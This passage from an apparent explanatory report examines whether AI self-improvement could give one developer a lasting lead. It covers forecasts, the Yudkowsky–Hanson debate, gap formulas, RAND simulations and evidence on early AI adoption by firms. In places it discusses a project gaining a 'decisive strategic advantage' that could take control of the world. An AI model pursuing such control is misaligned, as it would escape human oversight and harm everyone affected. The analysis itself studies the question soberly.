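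Forecasts of an explosion often assume that a million AI researchers can do far more than a hundred. Naam compares these assumptions with the experiments on groups of agents mentioned earlier and finds that the forecasts predict much larger gains on hard problems than the experiments showed, even for 100 agents. When he extrapolates both to a billion agents, the gap grows to several orders of magnitude. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless someone finds much better ways to divide up the work.

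Extrapolating from experiments with small groups to a billion agents is a large leap. Many people also credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a hard problem in mathematics. That example favours Patel if AI research is as easy to check as mathematics. Naam's conclusion is also about copies of today's models, but the feedback loop would keep replacing them with better ones.

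### What forecasters were asked

Published forecasts of an acceleration address different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a severe and urgent risk. An expert who put the chance of an explosion at 5 per cent could have given both answers.

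In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, published a paper on AI self-improvement. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that in one of their scenarios a year's worth of advances happens in weeks. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level in research, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top researchers. They also say an intelligence explosion is far from certain, and that limited compute, diminishing returns, slow training runs or difficulties with automation could prevent it.

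Making a year of progress in four weeks means going 13 times as fast. With the same chips, that would require an uplift of about 100, according to Greenblatt's formula. Millions of AI researchers would easily provide that if their work added up the way human researchers' work does, but Naam's evidence suggests that it might not.

In a pilot study in August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. If effective compute grows tenfold a year now, a threefold acceleration would mean growth of a thousandfold a year. A boom in chip production could contribute to that without any feedback from AI, while a smaller acceleration would not count. METR's later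 estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace makes 8 per cent look low, although the estimate covers one company and uses a different measure.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Jack Clark estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that some AI system would be able to build its successor without human help before 2029. His forecast is about ability, not speed. Such a system might still be too expensive to replace human researchers, and even full automation would not guarantee that progress would keep accelerating on its own.

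## Would the developers who automate AI research first keep their lead?

A lead of a few months can be worth very little or a great deal, depending on how capability grows. Suppose one developer follows the same path as another, four months behind. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's under the three growth patterns that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish. In the top row, capability starts at zero and rises by the same amount every year. The bottom row uses Solomonoff's schedule, in which capability reaches infinity at the end of the fourth year.

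| Shape of growth | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 3 years 8 months | After 3 years 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Exponential, doubling every year | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Infinite after four years | 1.11 | 1.33 | 2 | 5 |

Under exponential growth, the leader stays 1.26 times as capable as its rival, while under slower growth its advantage gradually disappears. In the bottom row, where growth is faster than exponential, the leader is only 1.1 times as capable three years before the final date, twice as capable four months before it, and five times as capable one month before it. The leader's advantage is smaller than under exponential growth until about 15 months before the final date, so a rival would get little warning.

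The follower still reaches every level four months after the leader, whatever the shape of growth. A large ratio between their levels makes a lasting difference only if the leader uses those months to stop the follower or to switch to a faster growth path. The follower could also catch up by copying the leader's methods.

### Could one project outrun the world?

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single project could go from a fairly weak AI to one that outclassed the rest of the world, possibly within weeks, because the AI would be improving its own ability to make improvements. He pointed to human evolution, in which modest changes to the brain gave one species an enormous advantage that other species couldn't copy. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily exchange what they had learned.

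On this view, two projects could be almost level and still end up far apart if one reached the threshold for self-sustaining improvement first. That project could have an overwhelming lead before the other got there.

Hanson replied with the example of an imaginary firm called UberTool, which claimed that its tools would improve one another so quickly that it would soon overtake the whole economy. Real firms buy most of their tools, because the rest of the world can usually improve them faster than one firm can. They also sell their own improvements, and competitors copy them. Hanson expected AI to depend more on a huge stock of separate pieces of knowledge, which developers would trade, than on a few deep insights that one team could keep to itself. Farming and industry both greatly accelerated economic growth, but other people adopted the new methods, and no single farm or factory took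 over the world.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson did not persuade each other, and in 2017 they disagreed about AlphaGo Zero. This Google DeepMind program learned to play Go without studying human games and surpassed all earlier Go programs within weeks. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple design could improve very quickly without outside help. Hanson answered that a board game requires far less knowledge than general intelligence does.

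Language models partly support both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. A single general design has learned a very wide range of skills, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But the models learned those skills from a vast amount of other people's writing, and several companies have built similar models at enormous expense, which fits Hanson's better. The main open question is whether rivals could still copy or buy improvements once AI systems were making most of them.

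### What a decisive lead would mean

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme kind of lead, a "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has this advantage if its technology and other strengths would allow it to take complete control of the world, even if it chooses not to.

Bostrom compared the likely gap between rival projects with the time AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Such a gap can last years, as when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If the transition in AI took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at once. If it took days or weeks, the first project might finish before the second began. With rivals four months apart, both would be in transition for most of a two-year period, but a six-week transition could end before the second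 project started its own.

### The record so far

Leads in AI have been short. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At a rate of 15 points a year, the best score rises by about two points in that time.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best models, or about five ECI points at the same rate of progress. A company that waits four months can therefore often get a model close to today's best without the leader's permission.

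This record favours Hanson, but it comes from a period when people still directed the research. Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens after the feedback crosses a threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has not crossed it. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best model to itself can be well ahead without leading the index.

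### How followers catch up

Followers can catch up in several ways, and the easiest is to read what the leaders publish. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the better rule for dividing training compute in 2022. Any company with enough compute could use these two advances, which account for most of the efficiency gains in Gundlach's estimates.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* reports that AI companies routinely offer their most sought-after staff pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A new employee may know which of a competitor's ideas worked and which failed.

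A follower can also learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. In a method called distillation, the follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. This gives the follower worked examples that it could not have produced itself. This is one reason the lasting American lead described in Anthropic's *2028* depends on restricting access to American models as well as to chips.

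Repeating an advance also costs less than making it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing. At those rates, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by almost 40 per cent in four months and 78 per cent in a year.

The follower can save even more on research, since a leader like OpenAI has used far more compute for experiments than for final training runs. A company that already knows which experiment succeeded can skip many of the others. Final runs took a larger share of compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, possibly because they were copying more and exploring less. But two companies are not much evidence, and they may have had less money for experiments.

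### How the gap could widen

A stable gap can hide two opposing forces. The leader may be working faster than the follower, while copying continually closes part of the distance. Measured in months of work at the follower's speed, the gap settles at:

gap = months the leader gains each year / share of the gap that copying closes each year

Suppose the leader works 25 per cent faster than its rival, so it gains three months a year, and the rival closes three-quarters of the gap each year by copying. The gap then settles at four months. These numbers are invented, but they show that the gap can hold steady even if the two companies aren't equally good at research.

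The leading developer could speed up its research by keeping its best models for its own researchers. Anthropic finished training the first of its three unreleased models in July 2026, according to The Indian Express, and had not released it by early November, so its researchers had been able to use it for at least three months. METR also identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022, but such models may help researchers more now.

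Rivals can't distil a private model because they can't query it. An open-weight developer four months behind the best public model could be seven months or more behind the best private one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that were right, seven months would be a large part of the time left.

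More compute also speeds up research. By Greenblatt's formula, a leader with twice the follower's uplift and twice its compute would do research twice as fast. If this also doubled the pace of progress, the leader would gain 12 months on the follower each year, and the gap in the example would grow from four months to 16. If secrecy then halved the share of the gap that copying closes, the gap would reach 32 months.

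More revenue can pay for more compute, as Todd points out, but the company that was ahead has not always grown fastest. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year, and OpenAI's roughly 3.5-fold. At those rates, a company with a fifth of its rival's revenue would overtake it in about a year and a half. Todd also notes that fierce competition from open-source models may keep prices below what the models are worth to customers, which would leave the leader less money to reinvest.

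A company that keeps its best model secret earns nothing from it directly and may lose customers to a competitor that sells a slightly worse one. The company has to decide whether the model is worth more to it for research than for sale.

Leaders can also choose to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown. If the leaders stopped for four months, a developer four months behind them that carried on would catch up.

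### What Anthropic's redactions suggest

When Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, it told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason that bears directly on Hanson's argument. In a statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish described such details as a possible "roadmap for others to go faster".

Anthropic apparently believes that part of its advantage is knowledge that competitors could apply from reading about it, since a roadmap would be of little use to rivals if the advantage came only from chips they could not buy or a model they could not use. This supports Hanson's view that improvements can be copied. Anthropic also kept most of the important evidence out of the public assessment, which shows how a developer can prevent copying.

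The redactions are evidence of what Anthropic believes, and the company has an ordinary commercial interest in keeping its methods private. The redactions don't show how much a competitor would gain from the methods, or how soon it would discover them independently. Hyperdimensional expects most of the automation of AI research to happen in private, in which case published papers will be less useful to followers than they were in the years of the transformer.

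### When a lead reinforces itself

In the formula above, the gap always settles at some size because the leader gains the same number of months every year. That changes if a bigger lead makes the leader faster. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) studies when this would happen between two countries or blocs with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can.

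Sytsma distinguishes a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary lead, from a decisive economic advantage. With a decisive advantage, the leader's gains widen the gap faster than the follower can close it, and nothing the follower could realistically do would restore the balance in time. This does not imply that the leader could take over the world. Sytsma also stresses that a large initial lead does not make an advantage decisive by itself, because the lead will fade if the forces that help followers are stronger than the feedback that widens the gap.

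The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in three things: the quality of its AI, how widely its economy uses AI, and its stock of hardware. Sytsma identifies three ways for a lead to reinforce itself:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI speeds up further improvement in AI, so the quality gap widens by itself.
- **Development flywheel:** wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, and better AI leads to wider use.
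- **Hardware reinvestment:** extra income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use, better AI and still more income.

The flywheel doesn't need any recursive self-improvement. If hardware is plentiful, it widens the gap when:

learning from use × effect of quality on use > catch-up rate in quality × catch-up rate in use

In one of Sytsma's examples, both effects on the left are 0.9 and both catch-up rates on the right are 0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the gap grows even though the follower copies quickly. In another example, where AI progress stalls, the effects are 0.05 and 0.1, and both catch-up rates are 0.25. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

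A shortage of hardware can hold the leader back or protect its lead. Another of Sytsma's examples has a learning effect of 0.2, a quality effect of 0.4 and catch-up rates of 0.15. With plentiful hardware, the gap would widen, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. When hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly, the condition becomes:

learning from use × reinvestment > catch-up rate in quality × (catch-up rate in hardware − reinvestment)

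With the example's reinvestment rate of 0.05, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap closes. Doubling reinvestment to 0.1 makes the left side 0.02 and the right side 0.0075, so the gap widens. Chip shortages would therefore help a follower only if the leader didn't put too much of its extra income into hardware.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In about a fifth of them, the follower eventually caught up. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. The remaining simulations also met the condition for a widening gap, but the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed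 how often the follower caught up.

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The number that determines whether a quality gap widens by itself was equally likely to take any value between −0.3 and 0.5, so 62.5 per cent of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. The ranges also favoured the flywheel, because the left side of its condition averaged 0.25, while the right side could not exceed 0.108 in runs without an explosion.

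Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion, 80 depended on hardware reinvestment and two depended on the flywheel alone. The flywheel usually ran short of hardware, and the gap then kept growing only if reinvestment sustained it. In this model, a developer can therefore gain an overwhelming lead without recursive self-improvement, but such leads are rare.

An intelligence explosion would also affect how well a follower could limit the leader's advantage. Sytsma simulated a strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and research, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. The restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Starting earlier helped, but the restrictions still failed in about three-quarters of the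 runs with an explosion.

Sytsma's model may underestimate how well followers can copy, because it keeps their catch-up rates constant. A follower that is far behind has more to copy and a stronger reason to try. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became faster as the gap grew, a gap that widened without limit in the model would instead level off at a finite, though possibly very large, size.

Sytsma set the upper limit for an intelligence explosion by assuming that only the leader had automated AI research and that a quarter of the resulting speed-up would remain as an advantage after rivals had copied what they could. He chose a quarter for simplicity. The first assumption doesn't describe today's AI companies well. Hyperdimensional observes that the major American developers are all automating research at about the same time and all adding very large amounts of compute.

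If several companies automate research within months of each other, the group is more likely to keep its lead over other developers than any one company is to stay in first place. The companies could overtake one another while leaving behind developers that have fewer chips and no access to comparable private models. To stay ahead of the others, a single company would probably need its acceleration to be short compared with its lead, or a way to stop its closest rivals from copying what its AI had discovered.

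## Do organisations that adopt AI early gain more than those that wait?

A law firm that has subscribed to a chatbot for two years gets the next model on the same day as a firm that signs up that morning. Neither firm owns the self-improvement loop, so the early adopter's advantage can compound only through what it keeps from one model to the next, such as its staff's know-how, its data, its reorganised workflows and the customers it has won.

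### How long a head start lasts

Suppose that each year a firm's staff learn 10 units of know-how about AI, and half of what they already knew goes out of date because the models change. A rival starts two years later, and its staff gain and lose know-how at the same rates.

| End of year | Early firm | Late firm | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
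| 4 | 18.8 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |

The early firm's stock levels off at 20 units, where the firm loses as much each year as it learns. Its lead over a firm that never adopts AI therefore stops growing at 20. Its lead over the late firm peaks at 15 and then halves every year.

If know-how never went out of date, the early firm would always be 20 units ahead. That lead would still matter less over time, because the early firm would have three times its rival's know-how after three years but only 1.25 times as much after ten.

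An early adopter's lead compounds only if its existing know-how helps staff gain new know-how faster than the old goes out of date. If half goes out of date each year, the lead grows by 10 per cent a year when each unit of know-how brings in 0.6 new units a year, and shrinks by 10 per cent when it brings in only 0.4.

These rates probably differ a lot between the things a firm keeps. Tricks for prompting a particular model may be useless within months, while well-organised records and loyal customers can last for years. A firm that adopts late can also hire people who learned elsewhere, and so start with some experience.

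A temporary lead can still be worth having. A firm that cuts its costs a year before its competitors can keep the savings as profit for that year, or lower its prices and win customers. Once all the firms have made the same cut, they tend to pass the savings on to customers because they are competing on price.

### What a firm gains by waiting

Falling prices are the main argument for waiting. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year, and that cheaper hardware and stronger competition account for the rest. On a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest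 band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall in prices. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. Zhu combined about 21,000 posted prices with a measure of each model's capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a confidence interval from about 10 to 59 per cent. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

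Both estimates can be right, because Gundlach and colleagues tracked the best-value models while Zhu tracked the whole market. Zhu also found that the price of any one model fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Almost all the saving came from new models that did more for a similar price, so a firm had to switch models to get it. An early user that built its systems around one model could miss most of the saving.

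A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per completed task. If tokens become 40 per cent cheaper but a newer model uses 1.7 times as many, the task costs about the same as before. Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, but in Zhu's data the quality-adjusted price per task shows no clear rise or fall. Zhu's data can't refute the 13-fold estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. They also rely on token counts from summer 2026 for every earlier month.

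Suppose AI could save a company $70,000 a year in staff time but would cost $100,000 a year to run. The company would lose $30,000 a year if it started now. After a 40 per cent price cut, the project would make $10,000 a year, and after a fivefold cut it would make $50,000, so the company should wait.

If the project cost only $50,000 to run today, the company would give up $20,000 by waiting a year. It would get next year's lower price whether or not it started now. Falling prices are therefore a poor reason to postpone a rented service that already earns more than it costs.

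Expected improvements in AI models are a reason to postpone spending that a company can't recover. For example, a firm might pay $200,000 for software that works around a weakness the next model doesn't have. A competitor that waited would save the whole amount.

Waiting also does little to cut costs for a firm that always wants the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before answering.

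### What executives report

Most firms have not yet noticed much effect from AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, 89 per cent of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. Even if every firm without AI reported no effect, so did about 84 per cent of the firms that used it.

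The average reported gain was 0.29 per cent over three years. The executives expected 1.4 per cent over the next three, far less than the hundredfold gains in Anthropic's scenario of compounding efficiency.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported higher figures from a survey of nearly 750 American executives. On average, they attributed a 1.8 per cent rise in labour productivity in 2025 to AI and expected a 3.0 per cent rise in 2026, according to the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*. The 2025 figure is six times the average in the larger survey, and it covers one year instead of three. Executives' estimates evidently depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

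Many firms have also adopted AI only lightly, and a firm that starts early on this scale could learn very little. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves for about an hour and a half a week. In the American survey, the median firm had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee.

Large organisations are expanding their use of AI agents faster than smaller ones, but survey responses do not yet show a clear benefit to profits. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. The share of respondents whose employer was using AI agents at scale rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22 per cent at smaller ones. The share of all respondents who saw any effect on operating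 profit was unchanged at 37 per cent, although 80 per cent said AI had made them personally more productive.

Only about 6 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said that AI had a significant effect and accounted for at least 5 per cent of their organisation's operating profit. McKinsey, which sells advice on redesigning work around AI, reports that these organisations do this instead of adding AI to existing routines. The redesign may be why they do well, but well-run companies might also be better both at redesigning work and at making money in general.

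### A company that set out to double its output

Data on individual workers can show whether gains grow with practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Merged pull requests are code changes that engineers submit for review and the company accepts.

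The researchers had records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, they measured how much each developer's output changed after they began using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Their main estimate is that developers produced 1.46 times as many pull requests because of AI.

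Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. If practice caused the later gains, a developer who started early would have an advantage that a newcomer couldn't buy. But the models also improved during those months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. When they tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases. The most productive developers may also have used AI more.

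The size of the gain is uncertain too. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, but neither was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. He and colleagues think these methods give too little weight to gains that build up over time.

More code also meant more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The company did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden drop in quality, though maintenance problems could take longer to appear.

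Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while output per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, even though the price of a given level of AI performance was falling. At about $10,000 a year per developer, the tool would still cost much less than another engineer.

### Practice or better models?

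A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), suggests that better models are the cause. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, who was less likely to have been using AI.

Across three generations of AI coding tools, from code autocomplete to agents that work alone, the number of saved code changes rose by up to 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by about 50 per cent, and the number of finished releases by about 30 per cent. People still had to review, combine and publish the code, which limited the final output. More new apps also appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps during their first three months showed no increase.

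To find out why the gains grew over time, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in early 2025. Their gains fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November. If practice had been responsible, the gains should have risen steadily. The underlying model of GitHub's code-completion tool did not change during the study of its earliest users in 2022, and their gains did not grow after an initial burst of activity.

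This counts against early users' expectation that their head start will compound, because a newcomer could also use Opus 4.5. But the evidence is not decisive. Code completion takes little learning, while practice may help more with agents. The people using Opus 4.5 in this group also had months of experience, which may have helped them benefit from it. A fairer test would be to give the same new model to experienced users and beginners and measure how long the beginners took to catch up.

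The study also measures individuals, whereas a company might learn things its developers don't, such as which projects to give to agents or how to organise reviews.

### Strong firms tend to adopt first

Comparisons of AI "leaders" and "laggards" often show that the leaders perform better, but the leaders may have been better before they adopted AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms in Britain with higher productivity, higher wages and more employees were more likely to use AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters were producing nearly two standard deviations more code than their colleagues before they adopted AI.

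Suppose one firm's sales grow by 6 per cent a year and another's by 2 per cent. The faster firm adopts AI, and its growth rises to 7 per cent. A comparison of the two firms now shows a gap of 5 percentage points, but 4 of those points existed before adoption.

Researchers can remove the growth gap that existed between early adopters and other firms before adoption by comparing each firm with its own past, but this doesn't show that AI caused the remaining difference. A firm might have won a large contract and bought AI to help with the extra work, in which case its growth would have risen anyway.

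Several studies have followed firms over time:

- Tania Babina and co-authors, in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (August 2026), measure a firm's investment in AI by the number of its staff with AI skills. Firms whose share of such staff grew one standard deviation faster had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024, or about 1 point a year, according to ITIF, an American think tank.
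- Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs*, linked AI spending to staff records at 21,559 American firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their employment by about 10 per cent after adopting it, while light spenders showed no significant change.
- Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, used the dates on which firms installed AI products. Firms that had adopted AI went on to file more patents than those that had not.
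- Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026) describes a study of more than 12,000 European companies in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent, with larger gains at medium-sized and large firms.

The study by Babina and co-authors offers the best support for starting early. They trace the productivity gains to "organization capital", durable knowledge of how to run a particular firm, which staff acquire by doing the work. An early user would need to keep this kind of knowledge. But the study measures the hiring of AI specialists and includes machine learning from before chatbots, so it is better evidence about firms that build their own AI systems than about firms that rent someone else's.

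In the spending study, heavy spending on AI may have caused firms to grow, or growing firms may have had more money to spend on AI. Employment can also grow without productivity growing. The patents are closer to a lasting advantage, since a firm can stop others from using them and many built on technology the firm already had. A single 4 per cent gain in productivity would not compound unless it helped the firm make further gains.

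These results mainly come from comparing firms that use AI more with those that use it less or not at all. To learn whether a firm that started in 2023 will still be ahead in 2030 of one that started in 2026, researchers would have to follow both after the second has adopted. Today's gap between users and non-users would be just as large even if late adopters could close it within a year.

### The productivity J-curve

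The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use the "productivity J-curve" to explain why a useful technology may seem to do little at first. When a firm adopts a technology with many uses, it has to retrain staff, redesign its work and develop new products. This takes time and money, but official statistics don't count most of the results as output. The statistics therefore understate productivity at first and overstate it later, when the firm benefits from investments that were never counted.

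Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson adjusted for uncounted investments connected with computer hardware and software, and estimated that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, AI investment was associated with faster productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. This looks like a J-curve, in which gains are delayed while firms learn to use a new technology. But improvements in AI could have produced the same pattern even if firms had learned nothing.

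A J-curve also requires firms to make the hidden investments. A company that has bought subscriptions but not changed how anyone works has little reason to expect a large delayed gain. Executives report light use, which suggests that many companies are in this position, so the small effects so far are only weak evidence of larger ones to come.

Even when the delayed gains are real, the first firm to invest may not gain the most. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. It assigns 10 of them to redesigning its work for two years. Output falls to 90 units a year during the redesign, then rises permanently to 115. Its rival waits two years and copies the finished design, which takes 5 employees one year. After four years, each firm has produced 10 units more than it would have without AI, and from then on they produce the same amount. The early firm gains more only if copying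 is harder than this, or if it wins customers who stay.

### Who gained from electric power?

Electrification is the usual historical example of delayed gains. The economic historian Paul David described it in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until around 1920.

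In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Manufacturing productivity rose very quickly in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration.

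The electrification of factories is the best case for expecting much more from AI than firms have seen so far, but it doesn't show that the earliest buyers did better than later ones. David argued that it was often unprofitable to replace a steam-powered factory that still worked well. Growing industries had an advantage because they were building new factories anyway and could design them around electricity. By the 1920s, a newcomer could use a design that others had spent decades working out. David's evidence is about whole industries, so it doesn't show how often individual early adopters kept their lead.

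Something similar may be happening in software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 per cent in codebases created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in older ones. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not explain the difference. If old systems are the obstacle, a company founded in 2028 could gain more from AI than an established one that bought it in 2023 and kept its old systems.
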